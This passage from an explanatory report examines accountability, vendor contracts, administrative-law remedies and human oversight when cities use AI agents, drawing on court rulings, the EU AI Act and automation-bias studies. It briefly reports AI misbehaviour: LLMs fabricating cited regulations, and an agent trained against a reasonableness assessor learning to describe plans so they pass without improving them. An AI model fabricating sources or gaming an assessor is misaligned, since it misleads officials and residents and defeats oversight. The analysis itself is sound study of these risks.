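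Cities also have to respect free speech and equal protection, so the ruling could help an artist if a city used an agent to screen out grant applications on disfavoured subjects. It offers less to the owner of the corner lot, whose dispute is about density and traffic. The point about authority could matter more often. If state or local law lets only the building official refuse a permit, and a mayor's aide refuses a hundred with an agent's help, the applicants could similarly argue that the aide had no authority to refuse them. Another court might find McMahon's reasoning persuasive, but it wouldn't have to follow a district court's decision.

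The government appealed on July 6, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the appeals court had not ruled by late August. One issue on appeal is whether the terminations violated equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The plaintiffs have also appealed over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, according to an announcement by ACLS, one of the plaintiffs.

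The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) reports that on November 16 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal in a related case about cancelled grants to University of California researchers. That left in place a ruling McMahon had cited, which found that the cuts probably violated the First Amendment. This is mildly encouraging for the NEH plaintiffs, but the Supreme Court did not decide who was right, and the NEH appeal is before a different appeals court.

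The case produced accountability by Bovens's definition, but slowly and only for the institution. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered a fuller search. In July 2025, before seeing these, she had concluded that the plaintiffs were not yet likely to win their claim that DOGE lacked authority, but the emails and testimony changed that conclusion.

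Her judgement came thirteen months after the terminations. She ordered the government to rescind the letters and notify everyone affected, but she did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The plaintiffs had sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities, so the ruling imposed no personal penalty on either.

### Three harder cases

Fox knew that he was using ChatGPT, chose the question himself and could have spent more time on the answers. When one of these conditions is missing, it is less clear who is responsible.

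Kingsland's council passed an ordinance without knowing that a model wrote it. Council members in that position are still accountable to voters, because they voted for the text and its effects don't depend on who drafted it. Their ignorance matters more in judging how much they are to blame. They have a good excuse if they asked whether anyone had checked the draft against the city code and were falsely told that someone had, and a weaker one if they never asked.

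But the city manager answers to the council, and the council can't ask how the manager checked the model's work if it doesn't know a model was used. The manager's silence is therefore a failure of accountability even if the ordinance is perfect.

A council needs to know when a model wrote the clauses it is about to enact, because perhaps no one at the city has read them closely. Councils don't ask whether staff used a template or a spellchecker, and disclosing every sentence that software helped to polish would be pointless.

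Suppose a vendor changes the model behind a permit checker overnight, and the next day the tool starts approving fences that are too tall. The vendor didn't know about the city's fence rule, and no one at the city knew the model had changed. This may not be a real responsibility gap, because city staff could have known that vendors update their models. They could have required notice of changes in the contract, or tested the tool every morning on old applications with known answers.

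A perfect score on such a test wouldn't rule out a small error rate, but a city that ran the test and missed a rare error deserves much less blame than one that ran no test. Either way, the building official has to explain the fences to the council and decide what to do about them.

The vendor's share of the blame depends largely on what it promised. If it agreed to give a week's notice before changing the model and didn't, it is clearly at fault. If the contract let it change the model at any time, the person who signed for the city should have to explain why they accepted that term. A city can avoid unannounced changes by running a downloaded model on its own computers, since that model changes only when the city changes it. But then the city has to find and fix the model's faults itself.

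Suppose a clerk has three minutes to review each refusal that an agent proposes, which means 160 refusals in an eight-hour day without breaks. If a proper check takes 25 minutes, checking all 160 would take almost 67 hours. Whoever set the target could have done this calculation, so they could foresee that most refusals would go out without a proper check.

Elish's idea fits this case well, because the clerk's name is on the refusal and a wrong one will look like the clerk's mistake. It is fair to hold the clerk accountable for errors a person can see in three minutes, such as a refusal addressed to the wrong applicant. The clerk should also report that the target is impossible, if they can do so without risking their job. The rest of the blame belongs to the manager. Investigators who ask only who approved the refusal will miss this, because the manager never handled the file.

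### What a contract can shift

A contract between a city and a vendor determines which of them pays for certain losses. It doesn't remove the city's duty to explain its decisions, and it generally can't take away the rights of residents who never signed it.

Standard software terms usually disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, exclude indirect losses and cap the vendor's total liability, often at a year's fees. In December 2024, OpenAI's terms for individual users capped its liability at $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever was greater. Under those terms, users were to check output before relying on it and could not use output about a person for decisions that could have a legal or material effect on that person, such as housing decisions. An official who uses a free account for city business, as Kingsland's manager did, accepts terms like these without anyone at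 the city negotiating them.

Suppose a city pays $60,000 a year for a permit checker, under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The checker misreads a setback rule, and thirty families each spend $20,000 moving a wall, or $600,000 in total. The vendor pays at most 10% of this, and only if the city can first show that the vendor broke the contract. The city may not owe the families the rest. California, for example, generally protects cities from claims for damages over permits that officials have discretion to grant or refuse. So the families could bear most of the cost of an error made by software they didn't choose.

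If the city insists on a higher liability cap, the vendor will charge more or buy insurance, and a small company may decide not to bid. It makes more sense to divide losses according to who could have prevented them. The vendor could accept a higher cap for changes it didn't announce, security failures and false claims about accuracy. The city would pay when its staff ignored a warning or used the tool for a purpose the vendor had ruled out. Some vendors ask the city to cover claims that third parties bring against them, but many US states restrict such promises by public bodies.

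The company that sells the permit checker often rents the underlying model from a larger developer, with which the city has no contract. The seller may be able to recover very little from the developer because of another liability cap in their contract. A small seller that promises the city unlimited compensation may go bankrupt before paying it, so proof that the seller is insured could protect the city better than a generous compensation clause.

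Residents can sometimes sue a vendor directly, and the liability cap in the city's contract would not normally bind them. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software employers use to screen applications. The judge accepted that a vendor could be liable as the employers' legal agent, meaning someone who acts on their behalf. She did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. If other courts extend this reasoning to tools that screen tenants for public housing, vendors will have a stronger reason to test those tools for bias.

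Dividing losses by fault works only if someone can establish what happened. For the fence permits, that means knowing which version of the model ran on Wednesday, what input it received and what the clerk saw. If the vendor holds those records and the contract doesn't require it to share them, the city may be unable to prove its claim or give the council a full explanation. A better contract would require the vendor to keep the records, report serious errors within a fixed time and send someone to answer the city's questions. It would also let the city withhold payment or end the contract if the answers are poor. The vendor would then be accountable to the city in Bovens's sense, because it would have to explain its conduct and could face consequences.

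## The legal right to reasons, a hearing and an appeal

A vendor's contract gives little help to a homeowner whose permit the city has wrongly refused, because she never signed it. She has to rely on public law, the rules that limit what government bodies may do and let people challenge them. The details differ between countries, but for a decision about a particular person or property, most legal systems require that the decision-maker has the authority to make it, the people affected get a fair hearing, the reasons are genuine, and there is a way to challenge the outcome. These requirements apply to work done with an agent even where no statute mentions AI.

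### How an agent can defeat each demand

In England, section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council delegate its functions to a committee, an officer or another council, but it doesn't mention software. If an agent issues refusals on its own, the council has to argue that an officer made each decision by setting the agent up. An applicant could reasonably reply that no officer looked at her case. Putting the right official's name on the refusal letter may not help, as the ruling on the NEH grants showed.

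Officials with the authority to make a decision often have a duty to use judgement. Seattle's staff had sometimes waived a land survey where the CivCheck software would have required one. If an official who may waive a survey always follows software that never waives it, the official has stopped using that discretion. English courts call this fettering a discretion, and it can make a decision unlawful even if the software applied its rule correctly.

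A fair hearing means that people can find out the case against them and answer it, and that the decision-maker considers the answer. If an agent finds a neighbour's old complaint in another file and uses it in a recommendation, the applicant can't answer the complaint because she has never seen it, and the planner may not know that it played a part. An agent that summarises her reply for the planner can do as much harm by leaving out her decisive point.

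Agents probably threaten the requirement for genuine reasons more than any other requirement, because they produce convincing text so easily. Suppose a planning director has already decided to refuse permission for a hostel because a friend of the mayor lives next door. The director asks an agent for a refusal letter and gets three paragraphs on parking, noise and height, all citing real policies. The agent could have written an equally convincing approval. Anyone who checks only whether the letter contains reasons will find nothing wrong.

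Courts sometimes reject reasons that officials found after making a decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court called the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census "contrived", because the evidence showed that the Commerce Secretary had wanted the question before he looked for a reason. In the 1990s, England's Court of Appeal refused to let Westminster City Council defend a housing decision with reasons that differed from those in its original letter (*ex parte Ermakov*).

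In both cases, the challengers could point to a mismatch in the record. An agent makes a mismatch less likely, since even the first letter will be polished. But if the city keeps its chat logs, a prompt such as "write reasons to refuse this" would be strong evidence for the applicant. Officials may write up their reasons after deciding, as judges do, provided those reasons actually led to the decision. A short dated note, written before anyone opens the drafting tool, would help prove that they did.

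A right to challenge a decision is of little use without contestability, meaning that a person can in practice get the decision reconsidered. Suppose an agent decides against an applicant because it measured from the wrong line on her drawings. If the appeals officer gives the same file to the same agent, it will probably repeat the error. If the city didn't store the agent's input, people may never discover the error. And if the applicant doesn't know that software read her drawings, she may spend her appeal arguing about policy instead of asking someone to measure again.

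### When a score counts as the decision

People can usually challenge decisions but not advice, so a neighbour who dislikes a staff report has to wait for the council to vote. Courts make exceptions for advice that largely determines the decision. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the US Supreme Court let ranchers challenge a wildlife agency's formally advisory opinion because it changed what another agency could lawfully do. An AI agent's recommendation rarely has that kind of legal force, even if everyone follows it.

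European data protection law gives more weight to how people use the advice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about individuals. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it applies under three conditions: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The word "solely" seems to let a city easily avoid the restriction by adding a clerk who clicks "confirm".

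The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had scored how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it withheld the details as trade secrets and argued that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Without this ruling, SCHUFA could have avoided explaining the score by saying that the lender made the decision, and the lender couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

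Suppose a city's agent scores applications for emergency housing from 0 to 100, and caseworkers refuse 196 of the 200 people who score below 40. The court's reasoning suggests that the score counts as the decision, even if caseworkers sign the letters. But the court didn't say what percentage would be enough, and a 98% refusal rate could mean either that caseworkers defer to the score or that they check every file and find the score nearly always right. To rely on the second explanation, the city would need records of those checks.

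Article 22 works as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. It has exceptions for explicit consent, contracts that need an automated decision, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the judges sent the SCHUFA case back to a German court to decide whether a national exemption applied. Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals that use their personal data, so it wouldn't help residents who object to a new zoning ordinance or a traffic signal plan.

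Where Article 22 does apply, a person can also ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. An LLM's own account of its answer may not qualify, because it does not necessarily match how the model reached that answer.

### A letter that nobody decided to send

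An Australian tax case raised the opposite problem, a letter that looked like a decision although no official had made one. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest that he had asked the tax office to cancel. An official typed some details into a template and didn't read the computer-generated letter before it went out. The letter stated that the tax office would accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest.

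In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against Pintarich by two judges to one. All three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt. But the majority held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest, because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

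Justice Kerr dissented, writing that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static". An official with the authority to decide had sent a letter that anyone would take for a decision. Kerr thought it would undermine administrative law if the tax office could disown the letter because of what the official had privately thought. The majority expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted that in 2018, and his doubt looks well founded now that AI agents can write and send letters.

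The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Still, the case is a narrow precedent. Pintarich raised arguments based on contract and on his reliance on the letter too late for the court to consider them. A legislature can also avoid the problem by declaring that a computer's output counts as an official's decision, as Australia has done for business name registrations.

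The majority's test could hurt or help a permit applicant. If an agent emails her an approval that no official has considered, the city might later say it never approved anything, perhaps after she has poured the foundations. If the agent sends a refusal, she could argue that her application is still undecided and that someone must decide it.

The European court looked at how lenders used the score, while the Australian majority looked at what the official had thought. Under either approach, a city could face legal problems if a clerk confirms all of an agent's refusals without reading them. In Europe, the agent may have made a decision that the law restricts, and in Australia, perhaps nobody has made a decision.

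### City uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses that matter to a city, including systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential public benefits and services, and systems that rank emergency calls. It also lists AI in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but only if the AI is a safety component, as Addleshaw Goddard notes. It doesn't list drafting an ordinance or summarising comments.

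In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software used solely to optimise performance or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by the transport industry partnership ERTICO, gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of a high-risk system. But the vendor of an LLM signal controller could argue that the controller only reduces delays and that the conflict monitor handles safety. A city could answer that a signal failure can trap an ambulance in a blocked street. The city has the better argument for a controller that runs many junctions, though no court has settled the point.

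Building permits are probably outside the list too. According to a recital explaining the purpose of the 2026 regulation, biased tools for scoring permit applications can shut people out of public services. But the tools appear there as an example of AI systems that are not high-risk. A homeowner seeking a permit may therefore have fewer rights under the Act than someone applying for housing benefit, even if a wrong refusal harms her more.

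A city can't avoid the high-risk label just by adding a human reviewer, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The AI Act exempts systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, if they don't profile people. But the Commission would judge linked agents as a single system if together they shape a decision. Suppose one agent extracts an applicant's income, another summarises her file and a third suggests whether she qualifies for a benefit. The vendor couldn't claim an exemption for the first two by calling them clerical, because their output feeds the suggestion. Judging the agents together seems sensible, because errors pass between them. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

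Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, watch for failures, stay alert to automation bias, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Giving a clerk three minutes per refusal and no power to depart from the target would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems, although infrastructure uses are exempt.

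None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the July regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same. A city that installs a benefits agent in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could have almost three years longer to comply than a city that installs one a month later. It isn't clear whether replacing the underlying LLM would count as a significant change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the 2030 deadline as covering any type of AI system intended for public authorities, but the regulation limits it to high-risk ones.

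Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. The right applies even if a person made the final decision, but it doesn't cover the infrastructure uses, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. The July regulation didn't postpone this article, so it has formally applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining them don't apply until December 2027. A resident who demanded an explanation today would probably get one only if the GDPR or national law required it.

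### Britain and the United States

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection rules took effect in February 2026, public bodies may make most significant decisions automatically. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to step in. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so having a clerk confirm a decision without reading it shouldn't be enough to avoid these duties. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

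English planning law gives people more practical help than any AI rule. A council that refuses planning permission must give its full reasons, and a homeowner can usually appeal for free within twelve weeks to a national inspector, who reconsiders the whole case. The inspector can correct an AI agent's mistake even without knowing that an agent made it.

The United States has no national equivalent of Article 22, but the Fourteenth Amendment bars cities from taking away liberty or property without due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process to require by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. Evidence that an agent often misreads drawings should therefore strengthen the case for a hearing. But an applicant must first show a protected interest, which is easier for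 a permit that staff must issue under fixed rules than for a rezoning that the council is free to refuse.

Houston's school district used a company's secret formula to score teachers and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The parties later settled. An LLM could pose the same problem even without a trade secret, because nobody can recalculate its output by hand.

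The table separates rules that a resident can enforce against a city from those that mainly describe good practice. The two can be hard to tell apart because official guidance can look much like law, particularly in a vendor's brochure.

| Rule | Does it bind a city now? | What a resident can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Yes | Human review and an explanation of a significant automated decision |
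| AI Act high-risk duties (EU) | Not before December 2027 | Overseen systems, for listed uses only |
| Commission's draft guidelines (EU) | No, and a final version wouldn't either | An argument about what the Act means |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Yes | Notice, a chance to comment, human intervention |
| AI Playbook for the UK Government | No | Evidence of what careful practice looks like |
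| Due process (US) | Yes | Notice and some form of hearing, if a protected interest is at stake |
| White House memorandum M-25-21 (US) | No, only federal agencies | Nothing directly from a city |

### Building reasonableness into the software

These rights all depend on someone noticing a bad decision and challenging it. *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes testing decisions before they take effect, using a supervisory program called the Urban Reasonableness Layer. The program is based on the "reasonable person", the imaginary careful citizen courts use to judge whether someone was negligent.

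The program would turn a request and any sensor data into a structured description of what the agent intends to do. It would then retrieve the relevant bylaws, court decisions and standards agreed with the public. An assessor would compare the plan with these and issue a penalty for each departure, and the program would use the penalties to train the agent to avoid such plans. Residents would set the thresholds over several months of online discussion, with translations and support for people with visual impairments.

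Mushkani gives the example of an agent that responds to a flood by sending traffic through disadvantaged neighbourhoods. The assessor would flag the unequal burden, and the agent would revise its plan until it met the city's equity standard, which residents would have debated before the emergency. This would expose a hidden value choice. Mushkani also recommends starting with one area, such as traffic routing, and giving AI little autonomy at first.

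Negligence law is an odd model for decisions about people's rights, though. The paper cites *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand treated it as careless to skip a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a manual check of a setback costs $30 in staff time, and a wrong refusal costs a homeowner $5,000. If the agent wrongly refuses 1% of applications, the expected loss is $50 and the city should check. If it wrongly refuses 0.4%, the expected loss is $20, and skipping the check is reasonable by this formula. But four homeowners in every thousand would still get an unlawful refusal, and each would still have a right to have it corrected. Reasonable care in running a system doesn't make every decision it produces lawful.

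The assessor also depends on the facts it receives. If the agent misreads a drawing in the first stage and concludes that a house would stand too close to the boundary, the assessor may judge a refusal reasonable. Training an agent to avoid penalties may also teach it to describe its plans in ways the assessor accepts, without improving the plans.

Setting the thresholds is difficult too. Mushkani acknowledges that participation may be unrepresentative, that non-experts may struggle with the technical choices and that people may try to manipulate the system. In a flood, there may be no time to keep revising a route, so someone must decide when safety outweighs the equity standard. The proposal hasn't been tested in a city. It seems most useful for referring doubtful plans to an official, who would still have to hear the people affected and give reasons.

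### A homeowner refused by mistake

Suppose a homeowner wants to build an extension 12 feet from her rear boundary. The rule requires about 10 feet, but the agent misreads it as about 20 and marks the application "refuse". A clerk confirms the refusal without checking the rule. In any jurisdiction, the quickest remedy is to send the planning office the correct rule and ask it to reconsider, but she should track the appeal deadline while she waits.

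In Texas, she has 20 days from the decision to appeal to the city's board of adjustment, a panel of at least five appointed members. The official must send the board the papers the refusal was based on, and she can request other records, such as the agent's output, under the state's public information law. The board holds a public hearing, must decide within 60 days of the appeal, and can make any decision the official could have made. However, state law requires 75% of the members to vote to reverse an official. On a five-member board she needs four votes, so she can lose even if three members agree that the refusal rested on a plain misreading. She then has ten days to take the case to court, which can overturn the board's decision if it was illegal.

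In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, the standard setback is 0.4 times the height of the wall, with a minimum of 3 metres. For a 6-metre wall, the formula gives 2.4 metres, so the 3-metre minimum applies. The agent left out the 0.4 multiplier and demanded 6 metres. The city must state the main factual and legal reasons for the refusal in its letter, which should make this error easy to spot, and she can inspect the file. She normally has one month to sue in the administrative court, or a year if the letter doesn't explain how to challenge the refusal. The judges investigate the facts themselves, and if her plans meet all the other rules, they can order the city to issue the permit. Such an order is a stronger remedy than a fresh review, but it may take far longer than the Texas board's 60 days.

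The German homeowner could also invoke Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling if clerks almost always follow the agent. She would have to show that the refusal rested on automated processing of her personal data, which is plausible because the application concerns her own home. But success would mainly get her a human review and an explanation rather than the permit she wants. The AI Act's right to an explanation probably won't help her even after 2027, because a permit checker is unlikely to count as high-risk.

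Neither homeowner has to prove that AI caused the mistake, because a setback is a fixed rule and the city got it wrong. The agent's role would matter more if the city had refused the extension as "out of character" with the street. An appeal body might then defer to the planner's judgement, and the homeowner would need the prompts and drafts to show that the planner never exercised any. The German homeowner is more likely to recover the cost of the delay. Cities in Texas are generally immune from such claims. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the law on regulatory authorities, which include building authorities, lets people claim compensation for financial loss from an unlawful refusal even if no official was at fault.

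## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

In both Texas and North Rhine-Westphalia, the homeowner needed a remedy only because a clerk had confirmed the agent's refusal without looking up the rule. Cities that use AI usually promise that a person checks its work. Human oversight means a person can understand, question, change or stop what an agent does. How much harm it prevents depends on when that person steps in and how people respond to answers from a machine that is usually right.

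### Approval, monitoring and audit

Reviewers who approve each output before the city acts on it can catch an error before it affects even the first applicant, so this kind of review suits decisions that are hard to undo, such as granting a demolition permit. But it takes a lot of staff time, because someone has to look at every output.

With monitoring, the agent acts while a person watches and can stop it. This is more realistic for traffic signals, but it only works if the person can react before the harm spreads. In the earlier example of a queue filling a block, an alarm at 20 waiting vehicles would leave an engineer about three minutes to work out what is wrong and restore the old timing. An engineer who has to phone the vendor to change the signal can't usefully oversee the agent.

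A later audit of decisions already in effect comes too late to prevent the first wrong refusal, but it can reveal patterns that no single file shows. If thirty refusals in a month wrongly cite a 20-foot setback, the agent is probably misreading the rule, whereas a single one could be a slip. The city then has to reopen those cases, or the audit will help only future applicants.

A city can combine monitoring with human review. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that detects worrying behaviour and then triggers a human review. A permit office could let an agent approve simple fences but have a planner review any file where the agent's measurements disagree with the parcel database.

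### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that the agent didn't write. If the agent recommends refusing an application, for example, a clerk needs the drawing and the zoning code to check the setback, and can verify very little from the agent's summary alone.

The reviewer also needs to be competent to use that information. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, found that more senior trainees were much less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The study included only 20 trainees, so the true effect could be much smaller.

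Reviewers need time most when an output is hard to check. Research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) suggests that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely too much on software. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as checking gets harder.

Reviewers who spot an error need the authority to correct it. The acting chair of the NEH recognised bad reasons for ending grants but couldn't overrule them. Reviewers also need some incentive to disagree. If confirming a refusal takes one click but rejecting it takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, a busy clerk will tend to confirm it. Some agencies require the justification and signature to prevent careless overrides, which is a reasonable aim, but a city could instead ask for a one-line reason either way. A clerk also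 has little reason to slow down if their manager only counts closed files. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured automation bias. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

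These gaps partly reflect the help that correct suggestions gave, so they overstate the harm compared with having no AI. The 30% error rate was also much higher than a city would tolerate, though rarer errors may be harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

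The AI in the mammogram study was simulated and gave only a category, but an LLM can also give arguments for its answer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a leading LLM gave them wrong advice.

However, in three public administration experiments in the Netherlands, participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published the experiments in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

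This doesn't contradict the mammogram study, because people may follow bad advice just as readily from a colleague as from a machine. For a city, that suggests the problem is partly how offices handle advice in general, and that a hurried director wouldn't check a junior planner's advice more carefully than an agent's. But the participants were considering one teacher, not working through a long queue, so the result may not apply to a clerk who has just confirmed ninety correct refusals.

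In the second experiment, participants were also more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence. A reviewer with this bias would correct some of an agent's errors but let through the ones that match a stereotype, so the final decisions could be more biased than the agent's own.

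The civil servants didn't show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers can learn to resist this bias, but nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

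### Where people did better with AI

Reviewers catch some errors in real government work. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a program that scores reports of possible neglect or abuse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff were less likely to follow a score when the program displayed a wrong one. They had other information about the family, which may be why they could spot the errors.

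AI can also improve officials' own answers. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to US food benefits, mentions a randomised trial in which LLM chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, but wrong advice left participants less accurate than they were without any.

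The most detailed recent experiment is reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They answered each question alone, then saw an answer with citations from CORA, an LLM agent that searches medical sources, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, the physicians corrected 110 that were wrong and changed 23 from right to wrong.

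CORA clearly helped the physicians, but they did less well as reviewers. Judging from the reported counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so a physician who accepted all its answers would have done better than the average physician who used judgement. In 48 cases the physician started out right and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. In 171 cases the physician started out wrong and CORA was right, and the physician failed to adopt its answer in 61 of them.

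*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate on their own than the AI was. A planner who knows the local code may well be more accurate on it than an agent, so review is most likely to help there. On general planning theory, the planner may do more harm than good by overruling the agent.

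*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where physicians' notes were so similar with and without the chatbot's help that a classifier could barely tell them apart. The chatbot may still have influenced the physicians in ways that don't appear in the notes. The similarity is good evidence that they weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes.

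### Citations, explanations and warnings

CORA's citations helped physicians correct wrong answers but also led them to abandon right ones. When CORA was right and the physician had started out wrong, 76.9% adopted its answer if they thought a citation supported it, compared with 34% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started out right, 34.8% kept their own answer if they thought a citation supported CORA's, compared with 92% if they didn't.

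The last two figures come from 25 and 23 cases. The physicians also judged for themselves whether a citation supported the answer, so some may have found it supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Still, a gap of 57 percentage points is hard to dismiss. A planning office could easily have the same problem. If an agent cites a neighbouring city's height limit for R-3 districts, the source is real and contains the limit the agent cites, so the reviewer has to check both that the source exists and that it applies to this city.

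The sources an LLM cites sometimes don't exist. *The Urban Professional in the Age of AI* (Deelstra, 2026) cites an audit of six commercial LLMs on urban infrastructure decisions, in which 51.3% of the regulations, codes and technical sources the models cited were fabricated or impossible to verify. The worst models also sounded the most certain, so a confident tone is a poor guide to which outputs need checking.

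*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the evidence on whether explanations reduce overreliance as conflicting. An explanation can expose a mistake or make it more persuasive. Telling people how uncertain the model is has worked better in several studies. For example, a clerk who reads "The rear setback is probably 20 feet, but I found two versions of the rule" knows what to look up. This helps only if the model is more likely to be wrong when it expresses uncertainty.

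How people work with an LLM also seems to affect whether they catch its errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people who used an LLM that researchers had loaded with plausible falsehoods. Those who relied on it too much often didn't read the task properly and copied whole paragraphs, while careful users made sure they understood the task first. The study doesn't show that making people read the task first would make them more careful, but a city could try it cheaply.

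### The argument that oversight policies backfire

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automation, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

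Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, as when London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. They also reject good advice. US judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants before trial, and tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Training doesn't eliminate automation bias, and it is odd to have people check a system that the agency probably bought because it outperforms them.

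He then argues that the policies do harm, because they make a poor tool look safe. An agency can praise the software when it works and blame the reviewer when it doesn't. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

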